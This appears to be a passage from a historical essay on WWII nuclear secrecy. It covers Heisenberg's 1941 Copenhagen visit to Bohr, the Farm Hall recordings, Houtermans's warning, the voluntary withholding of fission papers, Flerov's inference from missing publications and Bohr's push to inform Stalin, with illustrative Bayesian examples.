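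The historian Mark Walker doubts that Heisenberg wanted everyone to stop. In *Copenhagen*, a chapter of his book *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker (2024) points out that in 1942 Heisenberg sought support from Nazi officials by describing the power of atomic bombs and warning that the Americans might get them first. This is hard to reconcile with his having just tried to forestall all such weapons. Walker thinks Heisenberg and Weizsäcker were mainly afraid of American bombs falling on Germany. Cassidy had reached a similar view in Physics Today, suggesting that Heisenberg wanted Bohr to use his influence to stop Allied scientists from building a bomb. Elisabeth Heisenberg's memoir is evidence of the fear, though not of the request. She wrote that her husband "constantly tortured himself" with the thought that the better-equipped Allies might use a bomb on Germany.

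Gottstein concedes that Cassidy may be partly right. Bohr would in any case have found it hard to tell the two versions apart. He might have had some influence with physicists in Britain and America, but he had none with the German army, so even if the request for everyone to stop was sincere, he could have acted on it only by asking the Allies to stop.

Other writers think Heisenberg came to collect information. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose called the visit "an intelligence foray" to find out how far the Allies had got. On 4 September 1941, Weizsäcker passed German military intelligence a Swedish newspaper report about an American uranium bomb. The mathematician Peter Lax cited this report in the same 2003 exchange of letters as Bernstein, and wrote that the visit followed within two weeks. But the report can't have prompted the visit, because Weizsäcker had already written to Bohr in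 August that he and Heisenberg were coming. Powers adds that an official intelligence mission should have left traces in the German files, most of which survived the war, and that nobody has found any.

Frayn gives a more persuasive version of this theory. He thinks Heisenberg would have been "insanely incurious" not to look for some clue about an Allied bomb, but could also have wanted to discuss whether the Germans should work on one. A physicist deciding what to do about a weapon would naturally want to know what the other side was doing. Gottstein objects that Bohr was isolated in occupied Denmark and couldn't have told Heisenberg anything. But Cassidy thinks Heisenberg probably knew or suspected that Bohr was in touch with Allied scientists through the underground.

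Bohr thought Heisenberg was pressing him to cooperate with Germany. Seitz (2002), a former president of the American Physical Society, thinks officials in Berlin probably made this a condition of the trip. In *Heisenberg's message to Bohr*, the physicist Lipkin (2001) reports a simpler version that Bohr told a colleague during a visit to Israel around 1960. In it, Heisenberg announced that Germany would win and build a new Europe on quantum physics and nuclear energy, and asked Bohr to join. Lipkin's suggestion that the two men probably never discussed a bomb is hard to accept, because Bohr's own drafts describe Heisenberg talking about atomic weapons.

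Gottstein offers an innocent explanation for at least some of the pressure. Heisenberg knew that some diplomats at the German legation in Copenhagen were not Nazis, and he seems to have suggested that Bohr contact one of them if he ever got into trouble. One of the diplomats, Georg Ferdinand Duckwitz, later warned the Danish underground that the Germans were about to arrest Denmark's Jews. But this doesn't explain the remarks about German victory, which several Danes heard. Cassidy shows that Heisenberg made similar remarks elsewhere. According to a Dutch colleague, Heisenberg said in the occupied Netherlands in October 1943 that only Germany or Russia could rule Europe and that Germany would be "the lesser evil". So his political remarks in Copenhagen were probably not part of a special message to Bohr, though Bohr had no way of knowing that.

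Perhaps Heisenberg only wanted advice, or even absolution, from Bohr, his former mentor. Teller came to believe that Heisenberg had gone to him for moral advice. Cassidy objects that Heisenberg had for years turned to two older physicists in Berlin, Max Planck and Max von Laue, for such advice, and there is no indication that he ever asked either of them about fission. Gottstein replies that neither man worked on fission or was as close to Heisenberg as Bohr was. That is a fair answer about technical advice, but Heisenberg did not need a nuclear physicist's expertise to decide whether it was right to arm Hitler.

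Gottstein adopts Bethe's summary that Bohr and Heisenberg "just talked past each other, starting from different assumptions". Bohr remembered what sounded like an invitation to join the enemy, and Heisenberg remembered trying and failing to raise a question about the future. The summary describes what went wrong well, whether Heisenberg had come to plead, to spy or to ask for advice. But Gottstein goes too far in concluding that both men were right, because their different assumptions do not show whether Heisenberg's words justified Bohr's alarm.

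Bernstein, who disagrees with both Powers and Rose, wrote that we may never fully know why Heisenberg went. But the evidence favours mixed motives over any single one. Heisenberg was worried about a bomb, more about an American one than a German one, and wanted to talk to Bohr about it. He would have welcomed news of the Allies, and he thought Bohr should come to terms with a German victory. He may also have made a firm proposal for mutual restraint, but the evidence for that is almost entirely his own later account.

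### The army's decision and the meeting with Speer

Powers believes that Heisenberg obstructed the German project after the Copenhagen meeting, as might be expected if he had gone there to prevent atomic bombs. On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg and other physicists met Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, in Berlin. Speer recalled in his memoirs that Heisenberg persuaded him an atomic bomb was too large and uncertain a project for Germany in wartime. Powers writes that Heisenberg ended official hopes of a bomb "once and for all" at this meeting, and he considers it the best evidence of what Heisenberg had wanted from Bohr.

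The army, however, had already lost interest. Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), describes a 150-page report to Army Ordnance, the weapons office that ran the project, that strongly recommended building a reactor and producing bomb material on an industrial scale. By then Germany had failed to defeat Britain, the Russians were counterattacking and the United States was entering the war. Army Ordnance decided against the plan because a bomb was too far off and other projects needed the same resources. Walker holds that it made this decision on its own, more than half a year before the meeting with Speer.

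Historians don't quite agree on the dates. In *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Kant (2002) places the army's withdrawal after a conference in late February 1942, and thinks the final decisions about the project's future followed the June meeting. But on either account the army withdrew before Heisenberg spoke to Speer, who became armaments minister only that February. So at the June meeting, Heisenberg can at most have discouraged someone from reviving the plan.

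Heisenberg's conduct in February also fits badly with the idea that he obstructed the work. At the conference he told an audience of officials that a reactor would produce a new explosive. At Farm Hall in 1945, he recalled that large sums first became available in spring 1942, after the physicists had convinced the education minister that they had "absolutely definite proof that it could be done". According to Physics Today, "it" most likely means a bomb. He acted as a scientist would who wanted a well-funded reactor and no impossible deadline. He promoted the military potential of the work when he needed money, and stressed how far away a bomb was when somebody might have asked him to deliver one.

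Heisenberg's advice to Speer therefore reveals little about his motives. He believed that Germany could not build a bomb during the war, so he would have given much the same advice whether he was being honest or secretly opposed the bomb. Walker similarly asks why the scientists would have tried to prevent something they knew could not happen before the war ended.

### Farm Hall and the size of a bomb

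In the summer of 1945 the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded them with hidden microphones. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), annotate what the scientists said on 6 August, when they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg did not believe the first report. He suggested that some dilettante had bluffed the American government, and doubted that anyone could have separated ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked him, "But tell me why you used to tell me that one needed 50 kilograms." The critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is roughly 50 kilograms.

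Later that evening, after a second broadcast had convinced him, Heisenberg explained to Hahn how he thought one could estimate the size of a bomb. The calculation went as follows:

- To release enough energy, about 10²⁴ nuclei have to split. If every fission produces two neutrons and each of them causes another fission, this takes 80 doublings, because 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴.
- A neutron travels about 6 centimetres before it hits a nucleus, and then the next neutrons set off in random directions. After 80 such steps, a random walk ends up, on average, about √80 (roughly nine) step lengths from where it started.
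- Nine steps of 6 centimetres make 54 centimetres, so the uranium must be a sphere of that radius.

Heisenberg said this would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a uranium sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. His larger mistake was to assume that the uranium must be large enough to contain the whole 80-step walk. A bomb can lose many of its neutrons through the surface, as long as the ones that remain cause more fissions in each generation than in the last, so the sphere can be far smaller. Eight days later Heisenberg lectured to his fellow prisoners using essentially the correct theory.

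Accounts differ on whether Heisenberg was hiding something on 6 August. Powers thinks he had known a roughly correct figure for the critical mass for years. Besides Hahn's 50 kilograms, Powers cites the Speer meeting, where a field marshal asked how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city. Heisenberg answered that its active part would be about the size of a pineapple, which is not far off. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, argues that Heisenberg could have calculated the critical mass but refrained from working out a precise value. Gottstein also reports a theory by Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz that Heisenberg gave Hahn an outdated figure on purpose, because he still believed he was ahead of the Americans and was protecting his knowledge as a bargaining chip. Gottstein prefers a simpler explanation, that Heisenberg had only ever made rough estimates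 and had forgotten them.

The recordings support the simpler view. Heisenberg told Hahn that "quite honestly I have never worked it out" because he had never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. Bernstein and Cassidy find it absurd to suppose that he was still concealing a deeper understanding from Hahn. Charles Frank, a British scientific adviser whom Powers himself quotes, also gave evidence against concealment. He remembered Heisenberg presenting the faulty method in his lecture as the one the Germans had used before, and the corrected result as something new to him.

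Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, concluded that Heisenberg had not worked on atomic bombs during the war, because at the end of it he could not calculate the critical mass. The critical mass largely determines how much uranium-235 a country must separate, so someone directing an all-out effort to build a bomb would have needed it near the start. Bohr's impression that everything was being done in Germany to develop atomic weapons was therefore wrong, though natural after hearing a leading theorist speak of two years' work. This also means Heisenberg had very little to leak. He could tell Bohr that a bomb was possible, but he could not have explained how to design one even if he had wanted to.

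The recordings reflect less well on the physicists' motives. Weizsäcker said that evening that they had not wanted to build a bomb "on principle", and Hahn answered that he did not believe it. Bernstein and Cassidy note that in 1940 Weizsäcker had offered the army a proposal for making a nuclear explosive in a reactor. Laue, another of the prisoners, later wrote that the story of deliberate restraint had taken shape in dinner-table conversations that Weizsäcker led while Heisenberg stayed mostly silent. Laue heard no mention of ethics. Heisenberg claimed less on 6 August, saying that he had never thought they would make a bomb and that at the bottom of his heart he was glad. Because he did not know he was being recorded, this is better evidence of his feelings than anything he published later, but it does not show that he tried to prevent a bomb.

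### How much a deniable remark could tell Bohr

In 1941 Bohr had none of this evidence. He had to guess Heisenberg's purpose from a few guarded sentences, and some simple arithmetic shows why they could hardly have changed his mind. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that Bohr initially gives a 10 per cent chance to a plea for restraint and 90 per cent to all other purposes, such as spying or recruitment. Heisenberg then asks whether physicists should be working on uranium in wartime. If someone pleading for restraint would make this remark 30 per cent of the time, and someone with another purpose 20 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The rule for updating is:

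new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that Heisenberg is pleading for restraint rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14 per cent. Bohr should still think it much more likely that Heisenberg wants something else. To reach 50 per cent, he would need to hear a remark nine times as likely from someone pleading for restraint as from anyone else.

Several weak hints could in principle add up to a strong one. Six independent remarks, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise Bohr's probability that Heisenberg was pleading for restraint above 50 per cent. But remarks in a single conversation are rarely independent, because a spy who opened with a moral question would probably stay in character. Other remarks can also make a plea less likely. Heisenberg might add that he has worked on the problem for two years and knows a bomb can be made. If someone pleading for restraint is only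 half as likely to say this as someone boasting or recruiting, this remark and one with a ratio of 1.5 have a combined ratio of 0.75. The probability of a plea then falls to about 8 per cent, lower than it was before the conversation.

Heisenberg could not simply say something more revealing, because he wanted to be able to give the Gestapo a harmless account of the conversation. A plea for joint restraint would have been treason, while spying on Bohr or recruiting him would have been loyal service. Bohr and the police would therefore have been trying to distinguish much the same possibilities. As with the driver who hints at a bribe, a remark was safe only if a loyal German was nearly as likely to make it as a disloyal one. If Bohr knew only what the police knew, he could learn no more from the remark than they could.

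A friend can learn more than an eavesdropper only by knowing something the eavesdropper does not. Suppose, in another invented example, that Bohr and Heisenberg had agreed before the war that mentioning a certain old paper would mean "I am speaking only for myself, and against my government's wishes". The police would take the mention for ordinary shop talk, with a ratio close to one, but for Bohr the ratio might be 20, enough to raise a probability of 10 per cent to 69 per cent.

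Heisenberg seems to have expected their friendship to serve as such a code. Hans-Peter Dürr, a physicist who worked with him for many years after the war, thought Heisenberg had simply wanted to talk. Bohr and Heisenberg had once been so close that they could finish each other's sentences, and Heisenberg assumed he would only have to hint. But Bohr could not infer from how Heisenberg thought about physics whom he was speaking for in 1941. Bohr did know that Heisenberg had come as a guest of a German propaganda institute and had been defending the war, which was discouraging.

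### Why the warning failed

Fear contributed to the misunderstanding by making Heisenberg vague and Bohr silent. Weizsäcker later thought that Heisenberg had approached his subject much too slowly. He thought Heisenberg should have said at once that his life would be in danger if the wrong people heard what he was about to say, that the Germans were studying atomic weapons, and that physicists on both sides should conduct their work so that nobody produced a bomb. Gottstein reports that Heisenberg also regretted not being more direct.

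Bohr could hardly have misunderstood such a speech, but he might not have believed it. Risking one's life makes a message more credible only if the listener can see that the risk is real, and Bohr couldn't imagine that Heisenberg was discussing military secrets without permission. An agent acting under orders could have made the same speech safely. The Allies would have had similar doubts. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book, Reed (2025) argues that a message urging them not to build a bomb because the Germans were not building one would probably have looked like disinformation and encouraged their work on the bomb.

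The two men were also no longer equals. Heisenberg's advice to get on good terms with a diplomat would have been a kindness before the war, but it sounded like pressure coming from a citizen of the occupying power. Bohr could not safely question him about it. Teller put most of the blame on Bohr, arguing that someone who had spent his life teaching people to express the truth in imperfect language should have listened more carefully. This seems harsh, since Bohr was of Jewish descent and living under German occupation, and Heisenberg had been telling Bohr's colleagues that Germany would win.

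The order of Heisenberg's remarks may have mattered too. If he had explained how hard a bomb would be to build before saying that it was possible, an interruption would have done less harm. Bohr might then have left believing that Germany was studying a weapon it couldn't build in time, which is roughly what Heisenberg himself believed.

Bohr and Heisenberg met again that week, but apparently neither returned to the subject. When Jensen visited in 1942 and assured Bohr that the Germans were not making a bomb, Bohr and his colleagues thought he was honest but doubted that he knew about every part of the programme. After the war the Bohr and Heisenberg families took holidays together, but the two men never cleared the matter up. Bohr was still puzzling over it in May 1961, when he told a group of physicists in Moscow that Heisenberg was "a very honest man", and that it was astonishing how someone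 could forget his own views if he changed them gradually.

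## Houtermans's warning and the withheld fission papers, 1939 to 1942

About six months before Heisenberg travelled to Copenhagen, Fritz Houtermans sent the Americans a much plainer warning about the same German project. Physicists in the United States, meanwhile, were keeping their fission results out of the journals so that Germany would not learn of them.

### A message carried out of Berlin

Houtermans, a former communist with a Jewish grandparent, had left Germany in 1933 and later settled in the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police arrested him in 1937 and handed him over to the Gestapo in 1940. Max von Laue got him released that July and helped him find work in the private laboratory of the inventor Manfred von Ardenne. According to Kant, Ardenne's group had contacts with the main uranium project but did not belong to it.

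In spring 1941 Laue told Houtermans that Fritz Reiche, a physicist who had lost his post at Breslau under the Nazis, was about to emigrate to America. Houtermans had never met Reiche, but he visited him the day before Reiche left and asked him to pass on a message.

Reiche reached Princeton and stayed with Rudolf Ladenburg, an old friend and fellow physicist. On 14 April Ladenburg reported the message in a letter to Lyman Briggs, who ran the American government's Uranium Committee. The letter made four points:

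- Many German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg.
- Heisenberg was trying to delay the work because he feared what would follow if it succeeded, but he could not refuse orders.
- If the problem could be solved, the Germans would probably solve it soon.
- The Americans should hurry.

Reiche himself gave a similar account in a 1962 interview. He remembered Houtermans saying that Heisenberg could not hold out much longer against pressure from the government.

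Houtermans could speak this plainly because his listener, Reiche, was leaving Germany for good. Heisenberg, speaking to Bohr in occupied Copenhagen, wanted to be able to deny what he had said. Houtermans gave up that protection and trusted Reiche, with only Laue's word that Reiche was safe. If Reiche had been an informer, or had talked under arrest, Houtermans would have had no defence.

The content of the message also made it easier to believe. A German agent might well have asked the Americans to stop working on a bomb, but he had little reason to tell them to work faster. Reiche, a refugee from the Nazis, was also an unlikely agent. But Briggs knew the message's author only as a "reliable colleague", so he had to trust two intermediaries and a man he could not identify.

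Houtermans's friends could also hint successfully when they had to. While he was still in prison in Berlin, he asked a cellmate about to be released to telephone the physicist Robert Rompe and say "Fissel is in Berlin". Fissel was Houtermans's nickname, and Rompe alerted Laue at once. Laue then wrote to Houtermans's wife in America that her husband had been unable to read during his "illness" of two and a half years, meaning his imprisonment. She already knew about the arrest, so she could easily understand the hint. Bohr had no such background knowledge to help him interpret Heisenberg's remarks, and he had to work out something far more complicated than a person's whereabouts.

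### How accurate it was, and what the Americans did with it

Houtermans was right that a German project existed and that Heisenberg was its leading scientist, but wrong to suggest that a bomb might come soon, since the Germans had no working reactor. His account of Heisenberg's attitude is harder to assess. It is important evidence that Heisenberg's reluctance was not purely a post-war excuse, because at least one physicist was describing him as reluctant four years before Hiroshima. But Houtermans was an outsider who depended on what others told him. He had discussed the problem with Weizsäcker in January 1941, and they reportedly agreed that it would be better not to alert the authorities. Ten months after the message reached Briggs, Heisenberg was promoting plutonium to German officials.

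In August 1941 Houtermans described plutonium in a report in Germany, and copies went to Heisenberg, Weizsäcker and Kurt Diebner, the army's expert on atomic physics. Yet plutonium appears in neither Ladenburg's letter nor Reiche's recollection. The Americans therefore received a warning about Germany's intentions with nothing about its methods, roughly what a careful sender would want.

The warning seems to have had little effect. Reiche repeated it to ten or twelve physicists at Ladenburg's house, including Bethe and Eugene Wigner, and remembered that they listened closely and said nothing. Wigner was already working on chain reactions, but most of the others had no part in the project yet. There is no sign that Briggs changed his plans because of the letter. American policy changed later in 1941, largely because British scientists had calculated that a bomb could be small enough for an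 aircraft to carry. The Americans could check the physics in the British report, but Briggs could not check Houtermans's message, which gave him no new reason to think that a bomb would work.

Wigner recalled in his memoirs that Houtermans later sent him a telegram through Switzerland, telling the Americans to hurry because "we are on the track". Wigner remembered receiving it at the Chicago laboratory where he worked on reactors from 1942. If he was right, the warning was probably out of date when it arrived, because the German army was giving up on a bomb early that year.

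### Szilard asks for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

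The discovery of fission made Szilard's worry much more realistic. In January 1939, physicists did not yet know whether a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, as a chain reaction requires. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep the answer from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered his proposal with "Nuts!" In the reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, meaning about ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

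Szilard also worried about Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was likely to try the same experiment. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot that he might send a cable in a few weeks, and that he was writing only so that Joliot would understand it. He openly mentioned bombs and the danger of certain governments having them, but did not yet ask Joliot to do anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

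Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia. Fermi disliked holding back the results, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay publication. After the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to do the same, since they would know his results without revealing their own.

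On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Szilard's, finally cabled a definite proposal to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts but agreed to cooperate.

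Joliot's group replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because the American press had already reported similar work in Washington. This was a misunderstanding, as the Washington group had seen only the few neutrons that emerge some seconds after a fission. Szilard cabled back that publishing this was harmless, but Joliot answered that he wanted to publish now.

The official American history of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, also attributes the refusal to a published American letter. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power. The French doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement, or that private copies would stay out of Germany. They also thought the plan came from just two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and would have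 found it more plausible from Fermi or Bohr. Szilard had described the danger clearly, but he lacked the standing to persuade them, and they had already published by the time he properly asked for restraint.

### What the French paper set off

On 7 April the French submitted a second paper, which estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Soon after the paper appeared, scientists in Britain and Germany approached their governments, and Weart concludes that it triggered official research in both countries.

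That may give the paper too much credit in Germany's case. Paul Harteck, the Hamburg chemist who wrote to the German army that April, said years later, in a remark Kant quotes, that "the War Office had the money and so we went to them". With that motive, Harteck or someone like him would probably have written before long anyway. The German physicist Siegfried Flügge also discussed the uses of nuclear energy that summer in a scientific journal and a newspaper. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery in 1939, calls the prospect of an immensely destructive bomb "common knowledge". So Szilard was already too late to hide the idea of a bomb and could only hope to delay the spread of the details.

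Szilard's plan would also have had the drawback of limiting how laboratories shared results. In an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, one of the French researchers described the work of his group and Fermi's in 1939 as "a kind of collaboration by publication", in which each used the other's results. Szilard's exchange of manuscripts might have preserved some of this, but only among the laboratories that joined.

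### Physicists censor themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, or at least published much less, while Americans carried on. In February 1940, Szilard finished a long paper in which he calculated that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work. He held it back, but also used it to press the government. Einstein, who was helping him, let the White House know that the paper would appear unless someone held it up.

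In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper describing how uranium-238 could be turned into plutonium. Turner had not realised that this was the easiest way to make a bomb. Szilard persuaded him not to publish. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, reporting that they had made element 93, now called neptunium. Neptunium decays into plutonium, so they had published the first step of Turner's process.

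McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission. Szilard could have stopped them only by explaining why element 93 mattered. This is a basic weakness of voluntary secrecy, because after each such explanation one more person knows the secret.

Weizsäcker wrote a secret report on the same possibility in July 1940, about a month after the letter appeared. Kant notes that Weizsäcker considered only element 93, and not the plutonium it decays into. He may have got the idea from Berkeley, but he could also have reached it independently, since Turner had worked out a fuller version in May without seeing the Berkeley result.

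Scientists as far away as Britain protested about the publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun to organise a system for screening fission papers before publication. He chaired a small committee under the National Academy of Sciences and, on his own initiative, wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on the subject. His committee would pass harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones privately. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

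Within weeks Breit had control over American publications on fission, without government involvement. He succeeded partly because he offered authors credit later, so they had less to lose by waiting. The war had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. By then France was collapsing, so nobody needed Joliot's agreement any more.

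### The graphite measurement

The best-known argument for this secrecy concerns graphite, which can serve as a reactor's moderator only if it absorbs hardly any neutrons. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it extremely small. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he agreed to withhold it from publication when George Pegram, the head of the Columbia physics department, asked him to.

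In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement and concluded in January 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. His sample was most likely impure. Boron, a common impurity in graphite, absorbs neutrons so strongly that about four parts per million by weight double graphite's absorption. The Germans turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. Weart suggests that if Fermi had published his figure, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

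Publication might have helped Bothe, who would have seen from Fermi's much lower figure that something was wrong with his graphite or his experiment. The American silence was also effective here because nobody in Germany knew that a better measurement existed.

However, Bothe's result was only one reason Germany chose heavy water. Kant mentions two others. In 1940 Harteck tried dry ice, which also contains carbon, as a moderator, but he had too little uranium for the test to succeed. Heisenberg had calculated that a reactor using carbon would need much more material than one using heavy water. And from spring 1940 Germany controlled the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, so the choice looked more sensible then than it does now.

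Mark Walker has raised a more serious objection to Weart's argument. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle realised in 1941 that impurities could explain Bothe's result and told Army Ordnance, which decided that purifying enough graphite would cost too much. If Walker is right, the Germans had corrected the error themselves and chose heavy water anyway. Fermi's figure might still have changed the army's mind about the expense, since it would have shown that the Americans took graphite seriously.

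Even a working graphite reactor would have been a long way from a bomb. Bernstein writes that we can "only conjecture" what would have followed if Heisenberg had built a reactor capable of making plutonium. Withholding the figure was easy and sensible, and it may have deprived Germany of a useful second opinion, but the claim that it steered Germany to heavy water is too strong.

Secrecy also kept the figure from people on the Allied side. The French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 preferred heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

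### The gap that Flerov noticed

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. They announced this in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, Flerov went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that papers on fission had almost disappeared from the American journals and that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to tell Stalin.

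The gap was informative because fission had been such a popular subject. Turner's review of it, published early in 1940, covered about a hundred papers from a single year. One missing paper would have meant nothing, but physicists had no ordinary reason to stop publishing on fission altogether while they kept publishing on other subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Flerov had first put the chance of a secret American project at one in five. If such a gap would appear 80 per cent of the time with a secret project and 10 per cent of the time without one, the likelihood ratio is eight. The odds go from 1:4 to 2:1, so he should then think a project twice as likely as not.

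Breit's committee hid results well, as it had set out to do. Flerov did not learn from the journals how to build a reactor, or that graphite was a good moderator. But the committee did not manage to hide that results were being withheld. To keep the journals looking normal, it would have needed a steady supply of harmless papers by the usual authors, and it let too few papers through to disguise the change. Companies that withhold AI models have a similar problem, because competitors can notice what is missing.

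A gap in publication is useful only to someone who notices it and interprets it correctly. German physicists could have looked through the same journals, yet the news of Hiroshima astonished those at Farm Hall. Szilard had been quicker to draw such conclusions about Germany. In the August 1939 letter he drafted for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt, he pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. He was right to be suspicious, because the German education ministry had begun to organise uranium research that spring.

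Such signs can also mislead. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes Heisenberg's later statement that news of American military funding for atomic research reached Germany "almost simultaneously with the outbreak of war". He thought the news had made his own government take the subject seriously. But Roosevelt's committee first met on 21 October 1939 and promised only $6,000. The German army had already called its physicists together in September. If Heisenberg remembered correctly, the news was a false rumour, because the American programme did not yet exist.

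### Flerov's letter and the spies

It is easy to exaggerate the importance of Flerov's letter. Nobody has shown that Stalin read it, and Soviet intelligence already had much better evidence when Flerov wrote it. In autumn 1941 Soviet agents in London had learned that a British committee considered a uranium bomb feasible, and Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist working on the British project, had begun passing information to Moscow. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, had a memorandum on the subject drafted for Stalin in March 1942, a month before Flerov's letter.

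In September 1942, the Soviet government ordered scientists to resume work on uranium. Flerov's letters may have helped, since Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science, later said that Flerov's warnings had influenced him. Flerov's evidence was also easier to check than the stolen documents, which Beria suspected might contain false information planted by the British. Any physicist with access to a library could confirm that the papers had stopped appearing. But Flerov could only say that a secret project probably existed, while the spies supplied technical details, such as how the British planned to separate the isotopes.

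Igor Kurchatov, whom Stalin's government chose to lead the project, read the intelligence in March 1943 and considered it enormously valuable. After seeing its fragmentary remarks about making an explosive in a reactor, he went back to the *Physical Review* to study what the Americans had published about the elements beyond uranium before the censorship began. He worked out the plutonium route to a bomb from those papers and the stolen hints.

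## What the United States told the Soviet Union about the bomb and its safety locks

In early 1944, Niels Bohr began trying to persuade the American and British leaders to tell Stalin about the Allied bomb project, which Soviet spies had already been reporting on for more than two years. The leaders refused. President Harry Truman did mention a new weapon to Stalin in July 1945, thirteen days before the United States used it on Hiroshima, but he did not say that it was atomic. In the 1960s, American officials spoke more openly about a safer subject, the coded locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, because they hoped the Soviet Union would fit locks too.

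### Bohr's case for telling Stalin early

Bohr spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos and then wrote to Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British side of the project. According to Aaserud, Bohr proposed that the Allies tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, without explaining how to make one, so that the three governments could negotiate postwar control of atomic weapons. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's book of the same name, describes the idea as disclosing the history of the bomb's development but not the details of how to make it.

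Bohr expected the American and British lead to be short. Physicists everywhere had understood the principles before the war, and the work kept revealing easier ways to produce the materials and make them more powerful. He warned in a July 1944 memorandum, later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), that without an agreement on control any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, recalled in lectures printed in The New York Review of Books that Bohr had close friends in Russia and was certain that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not outlast the war.

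Bohr argued that the Allies should raise the matter while the bomb was unfinished and the Soviet Union was still an ally, when they could do so "in a spirit of friendly advice". If they waited until a competition was well under way, he wrote in March 1945, the same approach might look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept.

Bohr argued that governments could be sure of each other's sincerity only once they discussed what concessions each would make to an arrangement for control. Those concessions would have been evidence of sincerity, since a government planning to build bombs in secret would not want to make them. Everyone would need access to scientific discoveries, and each country would have to let an international body oversee its large industrial and military projects. Telling Stalin that the project existed was therefore only a way to start talks that would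 require much fuller disclosure from both sides. Bohr later called his goal an "open world".

### Churchill, Roosevelt and the Hyde Park memorandum

Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew both Bohr and President Roosevelt, took the idea to the president in early 1944. He reported that Roosevelt was impressed and wanted to discuss it with Churchill, so Bohr travelled to London with the message.

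A letter from Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist and old colleague, was waiting for Bohr there, inviting him to work in the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British secret service agreed that it might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project, and together they wrote a friendly refusal. Nobody knows whether Kapitza meant this, but the letter convinced Bohr that the Russians were interested in nuclear work. Bohr's contact with Kapitza later made Churchill suspicious of him.

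Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression" and "inarticulate whisper" would keep him from making his case, and Dale was right. Churchill, who was preparing for D-Day, spent much of the meeting arguing with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr had little chance to speak.

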